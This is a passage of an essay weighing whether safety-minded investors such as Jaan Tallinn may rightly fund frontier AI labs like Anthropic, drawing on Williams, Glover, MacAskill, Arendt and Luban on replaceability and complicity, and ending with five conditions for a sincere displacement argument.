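Owning a stake does not reliably keep investors quiet, as Tallinn showed in December 2026 when he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control. According to Dina, he said that AI was increasingly being used to build better AI and added, "That process needs to stop." He wanted a moratorium on training further models. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that he thought people could go on using existing models while they prepared to take the next steps more cautiously.

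This would very likely cost Tallinn money, because investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about thirty times its annual sales in the spring, are paying for models that do not exist yet. He also said the Trump administration took a step in the right direction when it stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, even though this hurt a company in which he owns shares.

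A sceptic could answer that the moratorium would let Anthropic keep selling its current products, spare it the cost of training new ones and stop its rivals from catching up. The BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's calls for regulation as an attempt by the largest developers to protect their lead. But Tallinn asked for limits on computing power in 2023, when Anthropic was not in the lead, and he was worried about AI before he invested in any lab. His opinions have followed the value of his shares much less closely than the sceptic would expect.

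Tallinn's example shows that an investor with a large stake can still call for measures that would hurt the lab, but it is weak evidence about other investors. He was already rich from Skype, well known for his warnings and committed to giving money away, so he had less to lose by speaking than a new millionaire would. An investor who kept quiet because of their stake would not have given the BBC an interview, and we would never learn that the stake had changed their behaviour.

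Moskovitz has also spoken out. On the day of the listing, he told the New York Times, "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." He had been a board observer at Anthropic, and he named the company, whereas Tallinn's reported remarks to the BBC were mainly about what governments should do. But Moskovitz had given his stake away more than a year earlier. That may have made it easier to speak, or the sort of person who gives away billions of dollars might have spoken anyway.

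We also can't tell what either man would have said if he hadn't owned the shares. Tallinn thought in 2021 that another lab meant "proliferation". If he hadn't been leading the lab's first funding round, he might have said so publicly then, when engineers were deciding whether to join, instead of two years later.

Even if the stake doesn't affect his judgement, it makes his warnings less persuasive. Dina reports that some critics regard stark predictions about AI as hype for the product, and a man with a fortune in Anthropic shares is easy to suspect of this. Wei Dai can give the same warnings without anyone accusing him of promoting his own shares.

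## If someone worse would have invested, is it right to invest?

It could be wrong for a safety-minded investor to back a lab even if a less scrupulous one would otherwise put in the same amount, and even if the safety-minded investor would make the lab slightly safer. Many people think there are things they shouldn't do even when somebody else is certain to do them.

### The chemist and the investor

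Bernard Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a book he co-wrote in 1973, describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. George is in poor health, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to someone who has no such scruples and would probably push the research harder.

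Utilitarians think the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare, so they would normally tell George to accept. Williams expected many people to doubt this answer. A safety-minded investor gets a similar offer.

| | George | The investor |
|---|---|---|
| What is on offer | A job in a weapons laboratory | A place in a lab's funding round |
| Who takes it otherwise | A more zealous chemist | An investor who cares less about safety |
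| The good of accepting | The research goes more slowly | The lab is somewhat safer |
| Opinion of the work | Opposed | Often mixed |
| Need for the money | Great | Usually none |
| Possible reward | A decent wage | A fortune |
| Who notices | Hardly anyone | Engineers, journalists and other investors |

George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example who is offered a job at a weapons lab, has a better excuse than most investors. If he refuses the job, his family goes on struggling, whereas an investor who stays out of a round only misses a chance to get richer. George is also obscure, and Williams doubted that anyone would treat his decision as a precedent, but people notice when a famous critic of AI buys into a lab.

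The investor may have a better defence if they think the lab does some good. Someone can fear frontier AI and still hope that it will cure diseases, or think that this particular lab does useful safety research. But an investor who thinks the lab shouldn't exist is in almost exactly George's position, except that the investor isn't poor.

George could also do some good after taking the job by working slowly, since every experiment he put off would be a small gain. Shareholders don't do the lab's research, so they can't slow it down this way. Any good they do has to come from using their rights, giving advice, or having kept out someone who would have done damage.

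### When the consequences favour accepting

Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), discusses a scientist who gives the same excuse for working on chemical weapons. Most of us wouldn't take this excuse seriously from a contract killer or a gas chamber guard, although somebody will always do those jobs too. But Glover thought that anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

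Glover distinguished this justification from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 bandits rob 100 villagers, who each have a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit takes a whole plate, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit has done, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit has still done a hundredth of the harm. In the same way, somebody who put $50,000 into Anthropic's $124 million Series A can't dismiss their 0.04% of the money as too small to matter, and can only argue that the company would have raised it anyway.

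Glover also rejected the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but if scientists did so only when an equally able colleague would otherwise take the job, there would be no more weapons research than before. Acting on a version of the question that ignores what other people will actually do can be disastrous, as when one country disarms while its enemies keep their weapons.

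His own answer was to examine the consequences more closely. Even if the same research gets done, a scientist who takes the job gives up the chance to do something more useful. Taking it also makes the research more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle might slightly discredit it. Anyone who accepts and then campaigns against such research will look like a hypocrite. And a scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive an employer every day, and may find it hard to avoid deceiving people outside work too.

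So Glover would allow an investment if its total consequences, including side effects, are at least as good as those of refusing. He thought a scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and almost no chance of another job, might reasonably accept the job. A refusal by somebody like the philosopher Bertrand Russell, he thought, would matter much more. A well-known investor is closer to Russell than to the unknown scientist, and would have to gain a good deal of influence over the lab to make up for lending it their name.

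William MacAskill, who helped to found the effective altruism movement, went further in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), arguing that people who want to do good should often take a well-paid but morally controversial job and give away much of what they earn. In one example, a graduate called Sophie could become an engineer at an oil company. If she turns the job down, someone else will take it and the company will emit at least as much carbon dioxide. If she accepts and donates generously, nobody is worse off than they would have been, and the people her donations reach are better off. MacAskill thought that even the people climate change hurts most would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation.

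He attached several conditions to this:

- If nobody ends up worse off than they would have been with the replacement, the harm the job does is no objection to taking it.
- If the job changes who gets hurt, the harm must be an unintended side effect. Someone who does less harm than the replacement then has a reason to take the job even without donating anything. Someone who does as much or more must do far more good with the money than harm in the job.
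- The job must not violate the person's deepest moral commitments, unless those commitments rest on a mistake.
- "Reprehensible" work, such as being a hit man or a concentration camp guard, is out of the question.

MacAskill's claim is also limited to what people have most reason to do if they want to help others. He set aside the question of what they are obliged to do, so his argument doesn't imply that Wei Dai did wrong by turning down the shares.

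A frontier lab resembles the oil company in that a catastrophe from AI, like climate change, would affect everybody. Swapping one investor for another therefore doesn't move the harm from one group of people to another, and if the factual premises are true, a careful investor makes nobody worse off. But MacAskill's argument depends on Sophie's decision carrying no risk of making anyone worse off. An investor who thinks there is even a 5% chance that nobody else would have supplied the money is taking such a risk, and can justify investing only if the expected benefits are much larger than the expected harm.

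It's less clear whether investing in a lab is controversial or reprehensible. Owning the shares is legal, unlike most of the jobs MacAskill calls reprehensible. But he drew the line partly by the strength of the moral objections, and an investor who thinks a lab has a 10% chance of killing everyone must admit that the objections to funding it are fairly strong.

His two historical examples suit different investors. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He could do this because he was in charge. A shareholder with 1% of a lab and no vote has no such control, and can't claim to be doing the same. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, which he hated, to support Karl Marx. His example fits the proceeds policy better, because that policy requires no control over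 the company.

A few years later the advice was much more cautious. MacAskill (2017), in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, says that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to choose a career that directly does significant harm, even if the benefits seem greater. Investors could reply that they only supply money and do no harm directly. That is true, but they are still fairly close to the harm if the lab spends their money on computing power to train a dangerous model.

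An investor displaced from one lab may move to another and displace somebody there. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect". If a careful investor displaces an indifferent fund at one lab, and the fund then displaces a careful investor at a second, the two labs together have the same mix of careful and indifferent shareholders as before. Displacing the fund then does good overall only if a careful shareholder matters more at the first lab.

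### Taking part in something wrong

Williams objected that utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses the job and the zealous chemist speeds up the research, the zealous chemist is responsible for that. George's opposition to chemical weapons is also one of the commitments that make up his character, and he would not be very committed to it if he dropped it whenever someone worse would take the job.

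But Williams did not think people should always refuse. He also imagined Jim, a visitor to a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will let the others go. A utilitarian would tell Jim to shoot, and MacAskill quotes Williams as supposing that the utilitarian is "probably right". Williams objected that utilitarians find the decision too easy. Jim has a stronger case than an investor, because he would certainly save nineteen people and the captives are begging him to accept. An investor can hope only to reduce a danger by an amount that nobody can measure.

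In reply to Williams, Glover associated this kind of refusal with the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person may see lies take over the world but won't help them do it. Glover thought that people who live by this rule keep their own hands clean and let other people suffer for it. He admired their honesty and horror of killing, which do a great deal of good, but thought we too easily conclude that an admirable person's decision must be right. If the factual premises are true, he would presumably say that an investor who stays out has let the lab become more dangerous in order to feel innocent.

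Integrity seems to work better as a defence of refusing to invest than as an objection to investing. Wei Dai can reasonably cite it to anyone who says he should have taken the shares. It is a weaker objection to someone whose deepest commitment is to making AI less dangerous, because investing might be a way for that person to keep the commitment. MacAskill would say that any remaining reluctance rests on a mistake. He may be right, but people should be wary when they conclude that their principles never forbade something very profitable.

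In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, an essay written in 1964, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (2023) discussed officials who had used the replacement argument to defend serving the Nazis. Investors' version of the argument has the same form, though no AI company is remotely comparable to the Third Reich. Arendt agreed that someone else could have done almost any official's job, but she thought this irrelevant to the official's guilt. A court tries a person, not a system, and can ask why that person took the post or stayed in it.

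Many officials in Nazi Germany said they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. Arendt replied that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". The government also used their reasoning. It introduced measures against Jews gradually, and people accepted each one because they thought refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

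An investor could go the same way by much smaller steps. They might back a new lab because someone else would have funded it, then accept a bigger model because a rival would have built it, and then accept weaker safeguards because the rival's are weaker still. Each decision might look sensible next to the alternative. After several years, the investor may have stopped seeing the stake as a regrettable necessity and become proud of it.

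Luban (2022), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, tested Arendt's warning on two lawyers who worked for the Nazi government. Helmuth James von Moltke, a member of the resistance, tried to make the army obey international law. Bernhard Lösener, a party member and the interior ministry's legal specialist on Jews, helped draft the Nuremberg Laws and fought to reduce the number of people they covered. Luban found that both men saved lives and neither lost sight of what he was resisting, and concluded that Arendt's position was too simple.

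Still, Luban was sceptical of much of Lösener's defence. Lösener said that a party zealot would have replaced him if he had resigned. Luban asked why Lösener assumed this, since Lösener's superior was partly on his side and would have picked the successor. Lösener also believed he had talked Himmler into sparing 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages, but Himmler may have had other reasons. An investor could easily make both mistakes, by imagining a worse replacement than the founders would have chosen and by taking credit for decisions the founders would have made anyway.

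Luban argues that only a continual effort to do some good, or to prevent some definite harm, can justify staying. He thinks the effort also requires allies and some room for manoeuvre, and that anyone without these should leave. He warns against what James Thomson, an American official who resigned over the Vietnam War, called "the 'effectiveness' trap", in which people keep quiet now to save their influence for something more important. An investor who never objects, because a really dangerous model may come along later, could end up never using their influence.

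### How much blame is left?

Luban judges how much blame such people deserve using a four-factor scheme from *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. The factors are how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the helper acted, how much the helper contributed, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

Whether the investor is replaceable matters mainly to the third factor. If the lab could easily have found the money elsewhere, it did not depend on this investor. That may reduce the investor's share of the blame, but the investor still supplied the money. Luban allows that we might sometimes excuse a person who says someone else would have done it, but adds that "it would be insane to deny causation". If an insider does both good and harm, the good doesn't erase the harm. Lepora and Goodin think that even someone who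 makes the right choice may have done something they must answer for. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whom Luban also discusses, is stricter and holds people accountable for any collective wrong they intentionally join, regardless of how much difference they make.

A safety-minded investor's knowledge of the risks counts against them. An ordinary fund may never have thought about whether AI could kill people, but the safety-minded investor has thought about it for years and supplied the money anyway. Their purpose is better than the ordinary fund's, because they want the lab to put safety first. But they also share some of the lab's commercial aims, especially if they need the shares to rise in value to pay for their grants.

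Most of the disagreement is about how wrong it is to build frontier AI. If building it is acceptable, the investor isn't complicit in anything and needs no excuse. Investors who say publicly that the lab's work could kill everyone can't easily use this defence.

### Do the people at risk have a complaint?

Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill never agreed to the risk and own no part of any lab. Suppose a company is going to send a lorry full of explosives through a town every day. A careful driver and a reckless one apply for the job, and the careful driver gets it. The townspeople are safer with her and would have chosen her if they'd had to choose. But they never agreed to the lorry, and they might well object when they learn that she gets a large bonus for every trip.

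She hasn't made them worse off, so by MacAskill's reasoning she has no victims. But they can still complain that she helped put them in danger without asking them, even though someone else also wanted the job. This complaint is weaker than the one they have against the company or would have had against the reckless driver. In the same way, the public can prefer the careful investor to the careless one and still have a complaint against both.

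A defender of the investor could reply that everyone who drives a car puts strangers at risk, and that nobody could get permission from eight billion people, so we normally let elected governments decide which risks are acceptable. This is a fair answer for ordinary risks, which are covered by laws, inspectors and insurance. It is much less convincing from an investor who believes governments have failed to control the danger from AI.

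The claim that the public would consent if they understood the choice also seems too easy. Jim knows what the captives want because they tell him, whereas an investor has to guess, and stands to make a lot of money by guessing that people would say yes. The investor could at least tell the public honestly about the danger and support laws that would let them refuse it. Giving up the profits would also answer the complaint about the bonus, but not the one about the lorry.

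### One investment or a policy

So far this section has considered a single investor deciding whether to take a single place in a round. In the 2025 LessWrong exchange about his investments, Tallinn disputed how much difference his money had made, but he acknowledged that it is fair to criticise his investing from the broader perspective of functional decision theory, and cited Wei Dai's refusal to invest as an illustration.

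Under functional decision theory, people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do, since they will all reach the same answer, whereas under the more familiar causal decision theory they should consider only the effects of their own action.

Wei Dai replied that he did not endorse using functional decision theory here, although he had proposed one of its forerunners, updateless decision theory. He said he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice and mostly relied on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. Tallinn apologised for misdescribing Wei Dai's view. He explained that he uses "functional decision theory" loosely, to mean thinking about policies for people like himself instead of individual acts, and that he thought he and Wei Dai were plausibly alike in the relevant way.

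Wei Dai suspected that the group whose decisions really match one's own is tiny, "basically just copies of oneself in other possible universes", because people differ in their attitudes to risk, their ethics and their intuitions about AI. The 2021 round supports him, since he and Tallinn both feared advanced AI and had the chance to invest in the same company, but made opposite decisions. The similarity between Tallinn's policy and Moskovitz's is only weak evidence against Dai's view, because people who know each other can arrive at similar policies by talking.

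Another commenter suggested a less strict version of the theory, in which people count to the degree that they reason alike. That might make Tallinn's use of the theory defensible, but nobody in the exchange could say how to measure that degree, and without a measurement an investor can't get a definite answer from the theory.

Tallinn's broader question is still a good one, and it doesn't need an unusual decision theory. Suppose ten careful investors could each take a tenth of a round. If any one of them refuses, a worse investor will certainly take the place. But if all ten refuse, worse investors will supply only 60% of the money, and the lab will go without the rest. In the earlier formula,

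net benefit = *q*·*d* − *s*·*a* − *e*

the illustrative values were 0.5 for the risk avoided (*d*), 3 for the harm of extra money (*a*) and 0.1 for the harm from endorsement and bias (*e*). An investor deciding alone has *q* = 1 and *s* = 0, and so gets 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4. If the ten decide together, *q* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.4, and the average for each place is 0.3 − 1.2 − 0.1 = −1.0. Every one of them can be right that their own investment does good, while the group does harm.

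With the same values, investing is the better policy as long as worse investors would cover at least about 89% of the round. If Tallinn is right that venture capitalists would have supplied an equivalent sum, judging the policy instead of the act hardly changes the conclusion about the money, and he may have conceded more than he had to.

The criticism is fairer when it comes to endorsement. Engineers might dismiss one worried investor as an eccentric, but if everybody who worries about AI invests, they will reasonably conclude that the lab is good to work for. Suppose this raises *e* from 0.1 to 0.5 for each place. Then the benefit is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even if worse investors would certainly have supplied all the money.

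Tallinn's policy could be "invest in AI labs" or "invest in AI labs that will get the money anyway", a difficulty Glover had already noticed in "What if everyone did that?" The narrower policy is much easier to defend, but people would have to apply it honestly, and most would like to believe that the money was coming anyway. Glover admitted that his approach might have terrible results if everyone adopted it, because most people don't think subtly and tend to favour themselves. He was prepared to let people act on it secretly in a few cases. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on his essay, describes the danger as people rationalising all sorts of terrible behaviour. An investor who defends a stake in public gives the same excuse to others, who may use it less carefully.

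Refusals can spread as well. Glover used "spiral" for cases where each person's choice affects how many others make the same one, as when people abandon a currency because they see others doing so. If a few respected investors turn a lab down and explain why, others may find it easier to refuse, and a lab that no respectable investor will fund may have trouble hiring. Nobody can say whether a spiral would start or how many refusals would be enough, but the possibility is a reason to refuse.

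Investors who want to act as a group can agree to do so. Tallinn's critic thought that people worried about AI should have coordinated to avoid helping another lab start. They could also have agreed to invest only if the founders accepted certain safety terms, which would have given them far more bargaining power than any of them had alone. Such an agreement works even if they think nothing alike. Its weakness is that a member who breaks it gets the shares and makes the others' restraint less effective. Breaking the agreement would be unfair to the others, much as it is unfair to stop pushing a car and leave everyone else to push harder.

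Relying on ordinary ethics worked well enough for Wei Dai's own decision, because he would have had no vote and so gave up no influence over safety by refusing to invest. It helps less when a lead investor could take a board seat that would otherwise go to someone reckless. Under ordinary ethics, we shouldn't take part in dangerous projects and we should prevent disasters when we can, but it doesn't settle which matters more when the two conflict.

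### Sincere arguments and excuses

None of these writers proposes a test for investors, but their arguments together suggest five conditions for distinguishing a sincere use of the displacement argument from an excuse.

1. The investor can name the likely replacement. "Someone worse" is not a name. Before investing, they should write down who would take the place, how much that investor would put in and what it would do differently at the lab. Other people can then compare the guess with how the same investor behaves elsewhere.
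2. The stake comes with enforceable rights, such as a board seat, a veto or enough votes to decide something. The careful investor must be able to use them well, or the replacement must have been likely to use them badly. If the shares carry no rights, it is hard to see what displacing anyone achieves.
3. The investor states an exit point in advance, meaning the conduct that would end their support and what they would do about it. People find it harder to forget that they chose a lesser evil when they have written down how much of it they will accept. Selling to someone worse may do no good, so they might instead refuse to buy more shares, resign from the board or transfer the stake to an independent foundation.
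4. The investor stays free to criticise the lab. They sign nothing that would stop them from warning the public about a danger, and they publish their doubts when they invest, while engineers are still deciding whether to work there.
5. The investor makes no personal profit. They promise to give away everything beyond the original sum, in a form they can't revoke, before the shares are worth much. George could fairly keep his wages because his family needed them, but few people who buy into AI labs could say the same.

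An investor can meet all five conditions and still be wrong about the facts, or meet none and happen to do some good. The conditions are useful because a sincere investor could accept them fairly easily, while someone who mainly wanted the money would find the last one very hard to accept.

Gaining enforceable rights over a lab can also cost investors some freedom to criticise it, because directors with real power usually have to keep the lab's secrets. Investors could ask for an exception to confidentiality for serious dangers, or at least for the right to say that they resigned over safety. Small investors will rarely get enforceable rights. They can still give their profits away, but they should defend the investment as a way of raising money for good causes rather than as a way of keeping out a worse investor.
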